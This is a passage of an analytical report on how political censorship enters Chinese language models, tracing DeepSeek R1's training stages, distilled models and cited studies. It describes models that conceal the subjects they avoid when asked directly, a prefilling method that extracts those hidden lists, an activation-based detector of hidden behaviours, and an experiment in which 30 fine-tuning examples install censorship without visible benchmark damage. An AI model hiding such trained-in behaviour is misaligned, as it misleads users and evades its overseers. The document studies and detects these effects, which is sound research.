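Developers can add to the web's existing censorship by choosing which web text to train on. The plainest admission of this is in *M6* (Lin, Men and colleagues, 2021), a paper on an early Alibaba model that predates the Interim Measures. Lin, Men and colleagues removed "sentences that contain words related to certain political issues" from the training text, along with sentences containing pornographic or offensive words. They do not name the issues, and they also list politics among the fields that good training data should cover.

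This kind of filter deletes sentences based on the words they contain, regardless of the opinion they express. It would delete a state newspaper's sentence about a banned protest as well as a dissident's, so it should contribute more to a model's ignorance of the protest than to official framing in its answers.

Later descriptions are vaguer. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024), a public corpus, uses a list of sensitive words to prevent harm to "national security and social ethics", but the examples it gives are drugs, violence and racial discrimination. It removes a text if characters from listed words make up more than half of any line. If the list included the four-character Chinese name for the June 1989 crackdown, the rule would remove pages about the crackdown that had the name alone on a line as a heading. It would keep many pages that mentioned the name in passing, because four characters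 are only a tenth of a 40-character line.

*WanJuan* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus used to train the Chinese model InternLM. The researchers filtered out pornography, violence, gambling, attacks and "other toxic themes", and the paper does not mention politics. About 1% of the text documents are Chinese news. The researchers also deleted near-duplicates, which would weaken the effect of official articles that many sites reprint word for word.

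*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) mentions two other Chinese corpora, SkyPile and CCI3. SkyPile's developers filtered out "sensitive data", which could equally mean political content or personal details such as phone numbers. CCI3 draws on "trusted" Chinese internet data. If the trusted sites are mostly official ones, choosing them would encourage official framing more than any list of banned words would.

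*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the company's web filtering as a quality measure. DeepSeek removes "batched auto-generated and templated content" so that training on machine-written text does not degrade the model. The filter might also remove some official statements that appear on many sites with small changes.

A technical report that doesn't mention political filtering is weak evidence that the company did none. The national standard requires companies to drop any data source with too much forbidden content before they file a service, so some filtering is likely even at companies that don't report it.

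### Language against country of origin

If the censored Chinese web were the main cause of political control, a model's behaviour should depend heavily on the language of the question. Pan and Xu tested this with 145 questions about Chinese politics, which they wrote in June 2023. The questions cover events that the government censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that China blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. All ask for basic information, as in "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu."

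They put the questions to four Chinese models and five American ones in 100 separate conversations, in a new random order each time. They asked Baidu's Ernie Bot only in Chinese and could not always complete 100 conversations with it. The table shows the results in Chinese. A "completely inaccurate" answer is one that lacks the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested.

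| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version (2023) | 3% | Not measured |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2% | 10% |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1% | Not measured |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 0% | 6–7% |

BaiChuan looks about as accurate as the GPT models, but it refused 60% of the questions, and those refusals can't have been counted as inaccurate. If the 8% of responses rated completely inaccurate is a share of all its responses, including refusals, then about a fifth of the answers it gave were completely inaccurate.

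The models that Pan and Xu tested in both Chinese and English refused more often in Chinese. However, the gap between languages within each model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that training data cannot fully explain that larger gap.

A small test of newer models supports the same conclusion. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models out of ten on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. All six Chinese models failed in both Chinese and English. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both languages, while MiniMax M2 scored five in Chinese and six in English.

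The argument from language is incomplete because what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama on Chinese state media, its answers became more favourable to China in other languages too, especially those with similar writing systems. Chinese developers may also filter their English text, and the rules on data sources give them a reason to. A model could therefore behave similarly in Chinese and English even if its pretraining data were the main cause of that behaviour.

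Pan and Xu's second test compares all 145 questions with 30 less sensitive ones, on subjects such as Deng Xiaoping, the Charity Law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused far fewer of the 30, so they were not simply worse at answering questions or more cautious in general. But Pan and Xu checked that information on the 30 subjects was available on Baidu, a censored search engine. Chinese web pages therefore cover these subjects, and a model whose training data lacked only the censored material should also do better on them.

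Some of the refusals they counted may also reflect ignorance. Their method counted short replies containing phrases such as "I cannot" or "I do not know" as refusals, so a model that had no information on a village protest in 2013 and said so would count as refusing to discuss it.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused almost none of the questions in Chinese, which is probably this study's best evidence against the idea that pretraining data explains refusals. OpenAI has not published the models' training data, but the phrase-completion test suggests that it included plenty of state media, so exposure to that material is not enough to make a model refuse.

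Pan and Xu accept that training data may explain part of the difference, and they warn that other wordings could produce different results. They also sent the questions through the companies' APIs, so some refusals may have come from filters rather than the models. The study's age also limits it, since only DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2025 and none of the questions concerns anything after 2022. Some newer Qwen models rarely refuse, so the same test today could miss much of the control.

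### Slanted answers and fixed refusals

Pretraining is a plausible source of slanted answers. State media repeat certain phrases often, and a model can learn them like any other common text. When Pan and Xu asked one Chinese model about internet censorship, it replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall. The model could have learned this answer from fine-tuning or from a large number of official articles in its pretraining data.

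Missing text is more likely to produce vague or invented answers. Another reply in the same study described the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology, a claim that would not appear in an official account. Pan and Xu note that completely inaccurate answers can come from blocking or from a model guessing when its training data contain little on a subject.

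A model is less likely to learn a fixed refusal by either route. Censored websites usually delete a page or publish the official version. They don't respond to a question about Tiananmen by apologizing for not answering it, though a model might pick up some refusals from chatbot replies that people have posted online. The wording of template answers could come straight from state media, but ordinary web text does not explain why R1 skips its reasoning before giving them.

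The pattern of refusals also looks more like a rule about subjects than a side effect of the data. Frank found that Chinese models that refused questions about Tiananmen did so even when the wording was mild, while Phi refused more as the wording became more provocative. A comparison of models from the same family also points to post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the base version of Qwen2.5 with the version Alibaba trained to follow instructions, and found that their internal activity differed unusually sharply on sensitive questions about China. The paper does not call this difference deliberate, because the comparison cannot separate an intended control from other effects of post-training.

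Pretraining could still contribute to refusals indirectly. Osmonbekov describes a report by Meta's Oversight Board, which asked ten commercial models, most of them American, to write criticism of various governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi, and one refusal included the statement that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. It may have learned about Chinese law in pretraining and learned to avoid illegal requests in post-training, without either stage being aimed at censoring criticism of China. But Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so developers can evidently train a model with knowledge of these laws without making it refuse.

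## DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1 compared stage by stage

R1 is the best model for telling the stages of post-training apart, because DeepSeek has described how it trained R1 and has released related models that skipped some of the stages. One of these, R1-Zero, skipped every stage that is likely to have carried political content. However, nobody appears to have published a controlled test on political questions of either R1-Zero or V3-Base, the pretrained model it was trained from. The available evidence is DeepSeek's own account of the training, a few comparisons of R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a study of internal activity in smaller models.

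### V3-Base and R1-Zero

DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the company added no machine-written text on purpose, but that some of the web pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models. V3-Base could also have learned chatbots' stock refusals from web pages.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3-Base using only reinforcement learning, with no example answers to imitate. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program awarded points for a correct result and for placing the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek used no reward model at this stage, so a learned preference for official answers could not affect the scores.

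The questions also left little room for politics. DeepSeek lists 26,000 maths problems, 25,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, 88,000 in total. But R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 in all, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a set of about 208,000 questions, more than twice as many as it lists.

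Like the others, the missing questions presumably had answers that a program could check. This makes political content unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because a program could also check the answer to a multiple-choice exam question on official doctrine.

### The four stages of R1

To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages. It calls the checkpoints from the first three stages Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, and does not seem to have released them.

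| Stage | Result | Training material | How political content could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning | Dev1 | Thousands of R1-Zero's solutions, in a more readable style | No obvious route |
| First RL | Dev2 | Questions with checkable answers | No obvious route |
| Second fine-tuning | Dev3 | 804,745 examples, of which 177,812 are general | Example answers to political questions |
| Second RL | R1 | Checkable questions, with general ones added for the last 400 of 1,700 steps | Reward models for helpfulness and safety |

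The first fine-tuning was mainly about style. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English, so DeepSeek had human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it. V3 had already been through its own post-training, where it may have learned political behaviour that its rewrites could pass on. But the solutions it rewrote were for problems in subjects such as maths and programming, so there was little in them to censor.

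In the first RL stage, DeepSeek used the same kind of rule-based scoring as for R1-Zero and added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. This reward has no political content, but it could affect political answers indirectly. It encourages the model to reason in Chinese when a question is asked in Chinese, and many models give answers closer to the official position in Chinese.

DeepSeek started the second fine-tuning from V3-Base rather than Dev2, so Dev2 could influence R1 only through the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples it helped to produce. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since expanded to cover R1, instead describes the second fine-tuning as continuing from the RL checkpoint. DeepSeek's own list of training settings is probably the better source. If it is right, R1's political behaviour almost certainly comes from pretraining, the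 second fine-tuning, the second RL stage or some combination.

### What the second fine-tuning could contain

About 22% of the examples in the second fine-tuning stage cover general tasks such as writing, factual questions, translation, role-play and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek reused parts of V3's fine-tuning data. It does not break the general examples down by subject, so outsiders can't tell whether they included answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen. If they did, DeepSeek could have taken those answers from V3's data or written new ones for R1.

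Political examples would be easy to overlook in a dataset of this size. A thousand of them would be 0.6% of the general examples and 0.12% of the total. Naseh and colleagues needed only a few dozen to make a small Qwen model censor questions about Taiwan, although R1 might need more because it is larger and was trained on far more unrelated material.

DeepSeek also left the reasoning out of some examples, and it mentions "hello" as a prompt that needs none. R1 could therefore have learned at this stage to answer some prompts without reasoning first, as it usually does with political ones.

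### What the reward models could add

During R1's RL training, DeepSeek used reward models only in the last 400 steps of the second stage. One model scored answers for helpfulness and another for safety, and either could have introduced a political preference.

To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of answers to the same question. V3 first wrote its own answer, then compared both candidates with it and picked the better one. If V3's own answer to a question about Taiwan repeated the official position, V3 would probably have picked a candidate that did the same. The helpfulness model could then have learned this pattern from V3's choices, even if nobody at DeepSeek intended it.

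The safety model is a more direct route for political controls because it was trained on data labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It scored the reasoning as well as the final answer. A response that discussed the facts of a banned protest before giving the official position could therefore have lost points for its reasoning, while a template answer without that discussion would not.

DeepSeek has not published its guidelines for labelling the safety data, but it has published the rules for the filter on its own service. When a user's question matches a keyword list, V3 reviews the conversation, and the system can then retract the reply. One of the 11 rules requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", and another forbids explaining how to bypass network restrictions. The labellers may have worked from similar rules, but there is no public evidence that they did.

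This stage included little safety training. If DeepSeek kept using 32 questions per step, the last 400 steps covered 12,800 questions. About 900 of these would have been safety questions if DeepSeek sampled each dataset in proportion to its size.

A small amount of RL can still have a large effect, but only on behaviour that the model already shows some of the time. Suppose Dev3 answered a political question with the official line with probability $p$. The chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers did so is

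$$1 - (1-p)^{16}.$$

If each answer has probability $p$ of giving the official line, the chance that at least one of 16 answers does so is 1.6% when $p$ is 0.1%, 15% when $p$ is 1%, and 81% when $p$ is 10%. If none of the 16 does, RL has no such answer to reward. So the second fine-tuning, or pretraining, would first have had to make official answers reasonably common, and RL could then have made them nearly universal.

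R1's stock refusal is especially unlikely to have come from RL, because the model would have had to produce, by chance, the same sentence that DeepSeek-V2.5 was already using. Reused fine-tuning examples explain the wording better, though not how often R1 uses it.

### A drop in Chinese factual answers

DeepSeek did not publish political test results for its checkpoints, but one ordinary benchmark may show the effect of the final stage. SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart, C-SimpleQA, consist of short factual questions. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

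| Model | SimpleQA (English) | C-SimpleQA (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 30.3 | 66.4 |
| Dev1 | 17.8 | 58.8 |
| Dev2 | 28.2 | 64.2 |
| Dev3 | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| R1 | 30.1 | 63.7 |

Between Dev3 and R1, the English score rose by about five points and the Chinese score fell by about three. In the first version of its report (January 2025), DeepSeek attributed R1's Chinese score mainly to a tendency to refuse certain questions after safety RL, and put the score without safety RL at over 70%.

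This explanation from DeepSeek itself is the best available evidence that RL contributed to R1's refusals. It also fits the English result, because general caution should have lowered both scores. But DeepSeek does not say which questions R1 refused, and Chinese safety training could have covered many subjects besides politics.

The explanation is also hard to reconcile with later tests by Naseh and colleagues, in which R1 almost never refused political questions in Chinese outright and gave template answers instead. DeepSeek may have counted template answers as refusals, or most of the refused questions may not have been political. Dev3's and R1's individual answers on the Chinese benchmark would settle this.

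### Why R1-Zero is the natural control

R1-Zero has the same pretraining as R1 but was not trained with R1's second fine-tuning stage or its reward models. If R1-Zero answered political questions plainly where R1 gave template answers, pretraining alone could not explain R1's behaviour.

V3-Base shares these advantages but is harder to test because it only continues text. R1-Zero learned to answer questions, using a fixed prompt written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. It also scores close to R1 on factual questions, so a general lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain any difference between the two.

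R1-Zero writes less well than R1, however. It scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers to everyday requests, while R1 scored 87.6%. It also followed formatting instructions less reliably than V3-Base did. A short or muddled answer about Xinjiang might therefore reflect poor writing rather than political controls, so researchers would need to include similar questions about other countries for comparison.

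The bigger problem is that R1 usually skips its reasoning on political questions, whereas DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for reasoning before it answered. When R1 does reason, it nearly always gives a full answer. If researchers ran both models in their usual formats, R1-Zero might therefore look uncensored only because it reasons first.

A fair test would run each model in two ways, once with the reasoning block open and once with the block already closed. The 2,880 ordinary questions from Naseh and colleagues would do, in both English and Chinese. These are some of the possible results:

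| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero answers plainly in both formats, and R1 gives template answers when its reasoning block is closed | Later post-training installed most of the control |
| R1-Zero gives official answers in both formats | Pretraining supplies much of the official framing |
| R1-Zero answers plainly when it reasons but gives official answers when it can't | Pretraining supplies the framing, and reasoning counteracts it |
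| R1-Zero uses R1's stock refusal | The pretraining text contained refusals by chatbots |

The evidence on pretraining makes the first result the most likely, perhaps with some official framing in Chinese, but this is only a prediction. Closing the reasoning block would also put R1-Zero in a situation DeepSeek never trained it for, so bad answers in that format would need careful interpretation.

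Even the first result would leave two candidates, the second fine-tuning and the second RL stage. Separating them would require testing Dev3, the checkpoint that had been through the second fine-tuning but not the RL stage with its reward models. If Dev3 already gave template answers as often as R1 does, the reward models could have added little. Outsiders can't run this test unless DeepSeek releases Dev3.

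### V3 against R1

The comparison researchers have made is between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant. DeepSeek made both from V3-Base with different post-training, so V3 is not an earlier version of R1, and a difference in their political answers can't come from the pretraining text alone.

Two tests found that R1 censors more, but the size of the difference varied greatly between them. Perplexity ran one of the tests when it retrained R1, and *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports the figures.

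| Test | Censored by R1 | Censored by V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues, about 10,030 prompts | 100% (by selection) | 13.4% |
| Perplexity, 1,000 prompts | About 85% | About 73% |

Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 censored, which explains part of the difference but not all of it. Of Perplexity's 1,000 prompts, R1 censored about 850 and V3 about 730. Even if V3 censored all 150 prompts that R1 answered, the other 580 it censored would be among R1's 850. If Perplexity had kept only those 850, V3's rate would have been at least 68%, still five times the figure in Naseh and colleagues' test.

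The two sets of prompts therefore probably differed before anyone looked at R1's responses. To see how much this could matter, suppose R1 censors 85% of both blunt and mild prompts, while V3 censors 90% of the blunt ones and 5% of the mild ones.

| Set of prompts | Blunt | Mild | Censored by R1 | Censored by V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly blunt | 800 | 200 | 85% | 73% |
| Mostly mild | 100 | 900 | 85% | 13.5% |
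| Mostly mild, keeping only what R1 censors | 85 | 765 | 100% | 13.5% |

Each model's behavior is the same in every row, but the gap between the models ranges from 12 points to more than 86. The last row assumes that, within each kind of prompt, V3 is no more likely to censor the prompts that R1 censors than the ones it doesn't. If both models tended to censor the same prompts, V3's figure would be higher.

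The real sets may well have differed in this way. Naseh and colleagues took most of their prompts from ordinary Twitter and Reddit posts, and their safety check would have removed some of the harshest wording. Perplexity's prompts covered frequently censored topics, but the article does not describe how the company chose the wording.

The tests also measured different things. Perplexity's judges rated answers for evasion as well as outright censorship, while Naseh and colleagues counted only refusals and slogans that did not address the question. If V3 often gave partial or evasive answers, it would score much worse on Perplexity's test. Perplexity may also have reached V3 through a service with its own filter, whereas Naseh and colleagues used a copy on Microsoft's cloud.

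Neither figure for V3 is therefore a good estimate of how often it censors political questions in general. The finding that R1 censors more than V3 is more reliable. A gap of 12 points on 1,000 prompts is too large to be chance, and the original R1 also gave fewer complete answers than V3 in SpeechMap's test in Chinese.

A more cautious model overall would be one explanation for R1's higher rate, but DeepSeek's own safety tests point the other way. The company put 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, to both models and had GPT-4o grade the answers. These are the results without DeepSeek's service filter:

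| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% |

R1 was more willing than V3 to answer harmful questions but less willing to answer political ones, so its political control probably comes from something more specific than general safety training. The safety test does not cover politics, since its four main categories are discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. DeepSeek did not report safety results for R1-Zero or the Dev checkpoints, so it is unclear at which stage R1 became less cautious than V3.

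It is also unclear why R1 would censor more than V3 if both were fine-tuned on some of the same examples. DeepSeek could have added political examples for R1, or such examples could have made up a larger share of R1's smaller selection. The second RL stage could also have strengthened censorship that was weaker in V3.

### Activity inside Qwen and an older DeepSeek model

Researchers can also compare the internal activity of a base model and its trained version, without reading any answers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* used this method in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B and an early DeepSeek model of the same size, to look for behaviour that appears only on certain subjects without specifying those subjects in advance.

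A model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. A base model and its post-trained version produce different activations on almost every prompt, because post-training changes the weights. Most of these differences are unrelated to censorship, so the researchers first tried to remove them.

They took the base model and trained it to reproduce the other model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The result is a reference model that should imitate the post-trained model on everyday subjects but has had little chance to learn any special treatment of rare ones. The researchers then gave both models new prompts and measured the difference that remained. With $h_l$ for the activations at layer $l$, the score of a prompt $x$ is

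$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_l^{\text{post-trained}}(x) \right\rVert.$$

The score should be close to zero for a question about baking a cake. It should be high for questions about Tiananmen if post-training taught the model to treat them differently, because the reference model will not have learned to do so.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test prompts, 518 groups of ten covering a wide range of subjects. The researchers specifically requested a few of the groups, including one on politically sensitive topics in China. They expressed each result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A z-score above 1.645 would put a group in roughly the top 5%.

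| Model | z-score by distance | z-score by direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.33 | 5.01 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.76 | 0.85 |

For Qwen, the China group ranked first among the 518 groups. If every group were equally likely to rank first, there would be a 1-in-518 chance of this result. The exact scores are less certain, because the paper's appendix gives both 4.40 and 3.60 for the same group without explaining the difference.

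The researchers ran the same procedure on Meta's Llama 2 as a control, and the China group scored below the average for ordinary prompts. Turning a base model into an assistant therefore doesn't always make Chinese politics stand out. Something in Qwen's post-training changed how the model processes these questions in particular.

The DeepSeek result is much weaker. The China group reached the top 5% by one measure but did not stand out by the other. The model is also a poor guide to R1, because DeepSeek trained it long before V3-Base. The paper calls it a base model in one place, which leaves some doubt about which version the researchers examined.

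The paper does not infer in its limitations section that Alibaba installed the behaviour on purpose, but its appendix describes the censorship as "deliberately post-trained in". The more cautious position is right, because Alibaba could have trained Qwen either to avoid these subjects or on unusually detailed answers about them, and either might produce a high score. Even Qwen's signal was weaker than that of every model in which the researchers or others had planted a hidden behaviour.

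The method also can't show how much pretraining contributes. It compares the post-trained model with its base model, so any slant that Qwen acquired in pretraining would be present in both and would largely cancel out. A high score means that post-training added something, but the base model could already have favoured the government's account.

Researchers could apply the same approach to R1 by matching V3-Base to it on ordinary prompts and checking whether Chinese politics stood out, then repeating the procedure with V3-Base and R1-Zero. If only R1 showed the difference, its later post-training would be the likely cause. This would take a lot of compute with models of 671 billion parameters, and the method has not yet been tested on reasoning models or on models larger than nine billion parameters. Asking R1-Zero the questions directly would take much less compute.

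## How fine-tuning examples and distillation carry the controls

Outsiders can't test Dev3, the checkpoint that would show how R1 behaved before DeepSeek applied its reward models. But DeepSeek released six smaller models that offer a partial substitute. It made them by fine-tuning four Qwen models and two Llama models on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's second fine-tuning stage. DeepSeek did no RL on these models afterwards, so no reward model ever scored their answers.

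The two Llama versions are the most informative because Meta had no obvious reason to train Llama to recite China's position on Taiwan. If a distilled version does this and the original doesn't, DeepSeek's examples are almost certainly the cause. The Qwen versions are harder to interpret, since Alibaba may have built controls into Qwen before DeepSeek fine-tuned it.

The original Llama still needs to be checked, because American models also refuse some political prompts. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1, like R1, refuses some content that has negligible malicious intent. The paper leaves the effect of distillation on refusals to future work.

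The answer also helps locate the source of R1's controls. If the distilled Llama models are heavily controlled, then DeepSeek's examples contained political controls, and R1 learned from those examples before its last RL stage. If the distilled models are hardly controlled, R1's reward models are the most likely source. Researchers have reported both results.

### From 0.15% to 80%

The four tests of the distilled models come from Naseh and colleagues, Cyberey and Evans's *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, and Rager, Wendler and colleagues' *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025).

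| Test | Distilled models | Prompts | What counts as control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | All six | 10,030 English questions that R1 censored | Refusals and slogans | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Cyberey and Evans | Qwen 1.5B, 7B and 32B | 1,455 from two public collections | Refusal phrases | 25% to 44% |
| Perplexity | Llama 70B | Over 1,000, in several languages | Evasive or "overly sanitized" answers | 80.53 |
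| Rager and colleagues | Llama 70B | Requests that the model wrote itself | Refusing at least half of six requests on a subject | Refusals in every Party-sensitive category |

R1 had censored all 10,030 prompts in the test by Naseh and colleagues. The 70B Llama version censored only about 15 of them, and the 32B Qwen version, which had the highest rate, censored about 30. Most of these cases concerned Tiananmen. In one, the user asked how questions about Tiananmen Square were affecting "our virtual citizen credits". The model introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning block, then gave R1's stock refusal.

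Cyberey and Evans found very different results for three of the same models. All three Qwen versions refused politically sensitive prompts about China more often than openly harmful ones. The 1.5B version refused 25% of the sensitive prompts and 7% of the harmful ones, the 7B version 32% and 23%, and the 32B version 44% and 26%. They refused about 2% of harmless prompts.

Perplexity published its figure to show how well its own retraining worked. It doesn't give the unit of the 80.53, presumably a percentage, or a score for the original Llama.

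### The subjects the 70B Llama version refuses

Rager and colleagues built a program that gets a model to list the subjects it avoids. The program writes the opening words of the model's reasoning, such as a statement that the model remembers the full list of topics to avoid, and the model continues from there. The program then uses each new topic to start another round.

A model could easily invent such a list, so the program checks every item. It has the model write six requests for help with the subject, then gives those requests back to the model. If the model declines to write or to answer at least half of them, the subject counts as refused. The researchers tested the method on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose safety training data are public. The method recovered about 30 of the 36 subjects in those data.

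The distilled Llama refused requests in every category that the researchers labelled as sensitive to the Communist Party. These include Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang, human rights, protests, the Chinese political system, censorship and COVID-19. The original Llama-3.3-70B answered in all of them. Here are some of the items on the two models' lists:

| | Original Llama-3.3-70B | Version distilled from R1 |
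|---|---|---|
| General safety | Hacking, torture, child sexual abuse material | Fraud, hate speech, medical advice |
| Politics | "Politically sensitive topics", politics, race, religious conflict | Xi Jinping, criticism of Chinese leaders, Chinese government policy, violations of the Party's leadership, the Russian invasion of Ukraine |

The original Llama's list includes politics in general, but none of its items mentions China. The distilled version also refused requests about a few non-political subjects that the original answered, including drug use and academic dishonesty. Distillation may have made the model slightly more likely to refuse requests overall, though that wouldn't explain such a specific set of political subjects.

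Some items on the distilled version's list, such as content that could damage China's image and interests, resemble the language of the Interim Measures. The resemblance is weak evidence about DeepSeek's internal guidelines, because Llama could have learned about Chinese rules in pretraining and repeated them when the program prompted it for forbidden subjects. The refusals are better evidence than the wording because the program tested them separately.

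When the researchers directly asked the distilled version which subjects it avoided, its answers revealed none of this. They note that their method can't determine whether a developer deliberately trained a refusal or the model generalised it from examples about something else.

### Why the tests disagree

The models themselves can't be the reason, because Naseh and colleagues tested the same three Qwen versions as Cyberey and Evans, and the same 70B Llama version as the other two teams. Sampling is also an unlikely explanation, because Cyberey and Evans used the same temperature as Naseh and colleagues, 0.6. Quantization doesn't explain the long list of refused subjects either, because that list came from the 70B model at its normal 16-bit precision.

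Cyberey and Evans reported a higher rate than Naseh and colleagues, and the difference in scoring makes that harder to explain. Cyberey and Evans searched only for refusal phrases, whereas Naseh and colleagues also counted slogans, which should have given them the higher rate. However, scoring probably explains part of Perplexity's 80.53, because an answer that addresses the question but leaves out the worst facts could count as "overly sanitized".

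The choice of prompts probably explains some of the gap. Naseh and colleagues screened out unsafe questions, partly with the help of a small Llama model. Cyberey and Evans did not, and one of their two collections appears to be a version of the set that o3-mini-high mostly declined. The other contains prompts that an earlier Qwen model had refused, which could raise the rate for models built on Qwen. But general caution can't fully explain the refusals, because the distilled models refused these prompts more often than openly harmful ones.

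A single line break could explain much of the rest. The distilled models sometimes skip their reasoning, and DeepSeek recommends preventing this by starting each reply with the marker that opens the reasoning block, followed by a line break. When a model writes this part itself, it usually goes on to reason after one line break and to close the block after two. Supplying the single line break therefore makes the model more likely to reason.

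Cyberey and Evans supplied the marker but not the line break, and their models skipped reasoning on 60% to 75% of the sensitive prompts. Naseh and colleagues don't state which format they used for the distilled models. They followed DeepSeek's advice on temperature, so they may well have followed its advice on the line break too.

Cyberey and Evans report how many refusals came with an empty reasoning block, so we can roughly check how often each model refused when it did reason.

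| Distilled Qwen version | Refused, all 1,455 sensitive prompts | Refused, only where the model reasoned | Censored in the test by Naseh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 25.0% | 0.3% | 0.26% |
| 7B | 32.4% | 3.9% | 0.29% |
| 32B | 43.6% | 7.9% | 0.30% |

Counting only responses with reasoning removes almost the entire gap for the smallest model and most of it for the other two, where the difference in prompts could account for the rest. The check is imperfect because the prompts where the models skipped reasoning were probably more sensitive. If the format had forced the models to reason about those too, they might have refused more often than the middle column suggests.

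The few censored responses that Naseh and colleagues found also fit this explanation. Nearly all of them contained some reasoning, and the 70B Llama version never gave a censored answer with an empty reasoning block, as one would expect if the format made the models reason first. But nobody has published a test of the same prompts in both formats, so the line break explanation remains a well-supported guess.

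Language is another possible cause, though there is less evidence for it. The program Rager and colleagues used switches its instructions to Chinese when a subject contains Chinese characters, and most of the items on the distilled Llama's list did. Perplexity used prompts in several languages, while Naseh and colleagues used only English. Several Chinese models are much more controlled in Chinese, and a Llama that learned from a Chinese developer's examples might be too.

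A team could separate these explanations by putting the same 10,030 questions to the 70B Llama version in English and Chinese, with and without the line break, and to the original Llama in both languages. Models of this size run on a few GPUs, so the experiment would be inexpensive and far easier than testing R1.

### Thirty examples about Taiwan

A developer that puts political examples into its fine-tuning data may not need many. Naseh and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model. They added up to 30 questions about Taiwan to a public set of 1,000 reasoning examples, pairing each question with an empty reasoning block and one of R1's template answers. They then fine-tuned the model with five passes through the mixture.

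To measure the effect, they held out 200 other questions about Taiwan and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. They also tried different ways of choosing ten examples.

| Added examples | Censored answers to the 200 new Taiwan questions |
|---|---|
| 10 template answers, chosen at random | 82.0% |
| 10 template answers, one from each of ten subtopics | 84.5% |
| 10 copies of a fixed refusal, each with a different question | 98.5% |
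| 30 template answers, chosen at random | 95.5% |

Ten examples were enough to make the model censor four out of five new questions. Covering more subtopics made little difference. The gap between 82.0% and 84.5% is five questions out of 200, which could easily be chance.

Replacing the template answers with a fixed refusal had a much larger effect. The researchers suggest that identical text is easier to memorise. Over five passes, the model trains on the same refusal 50 times but on each of the ten template answers only five times. The scoring could also explain part of the difference. A model that has half-learned a template might add enough relevant information for the judge to pass its answer, but the judge is unlikely to misjudge a refusal.

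R1 almost always gives template answers. If DeepSeek used fine-tuning examples to install this behaviour, it didn't use the kind that works best on a small model, perhaps because the national standard limits refusals.

The added examples did little visible damage to the model's reasoning:

| Added examples | AIME 2024 (maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 84.6% | 41.9% |
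| 1 | 10.0% | 81.0% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 81.0% | 44.9% |
| 30 | 20.0% | 81.2% | 43.4% |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 16.7% and 20% is one problem. The MATH-500 score fell by about three points whether one example was added or 30. A company that ran only its usual benchmarks would probably not notice that it had trained a model on censored examples.

The censorship spread beyond Taiwan. When Naseh and colleagues asked the model 200 questions from ten other sensitive categories, it censored more of them as the number of Taiwan examples rose, though the effect was weaker than on Taiwan itself. The model also began to answer some biology, chemistry and physics questions without reasoning first. This shows that it had partly learned to skip reasoning in general, though those answers weren't necessarily wrong.

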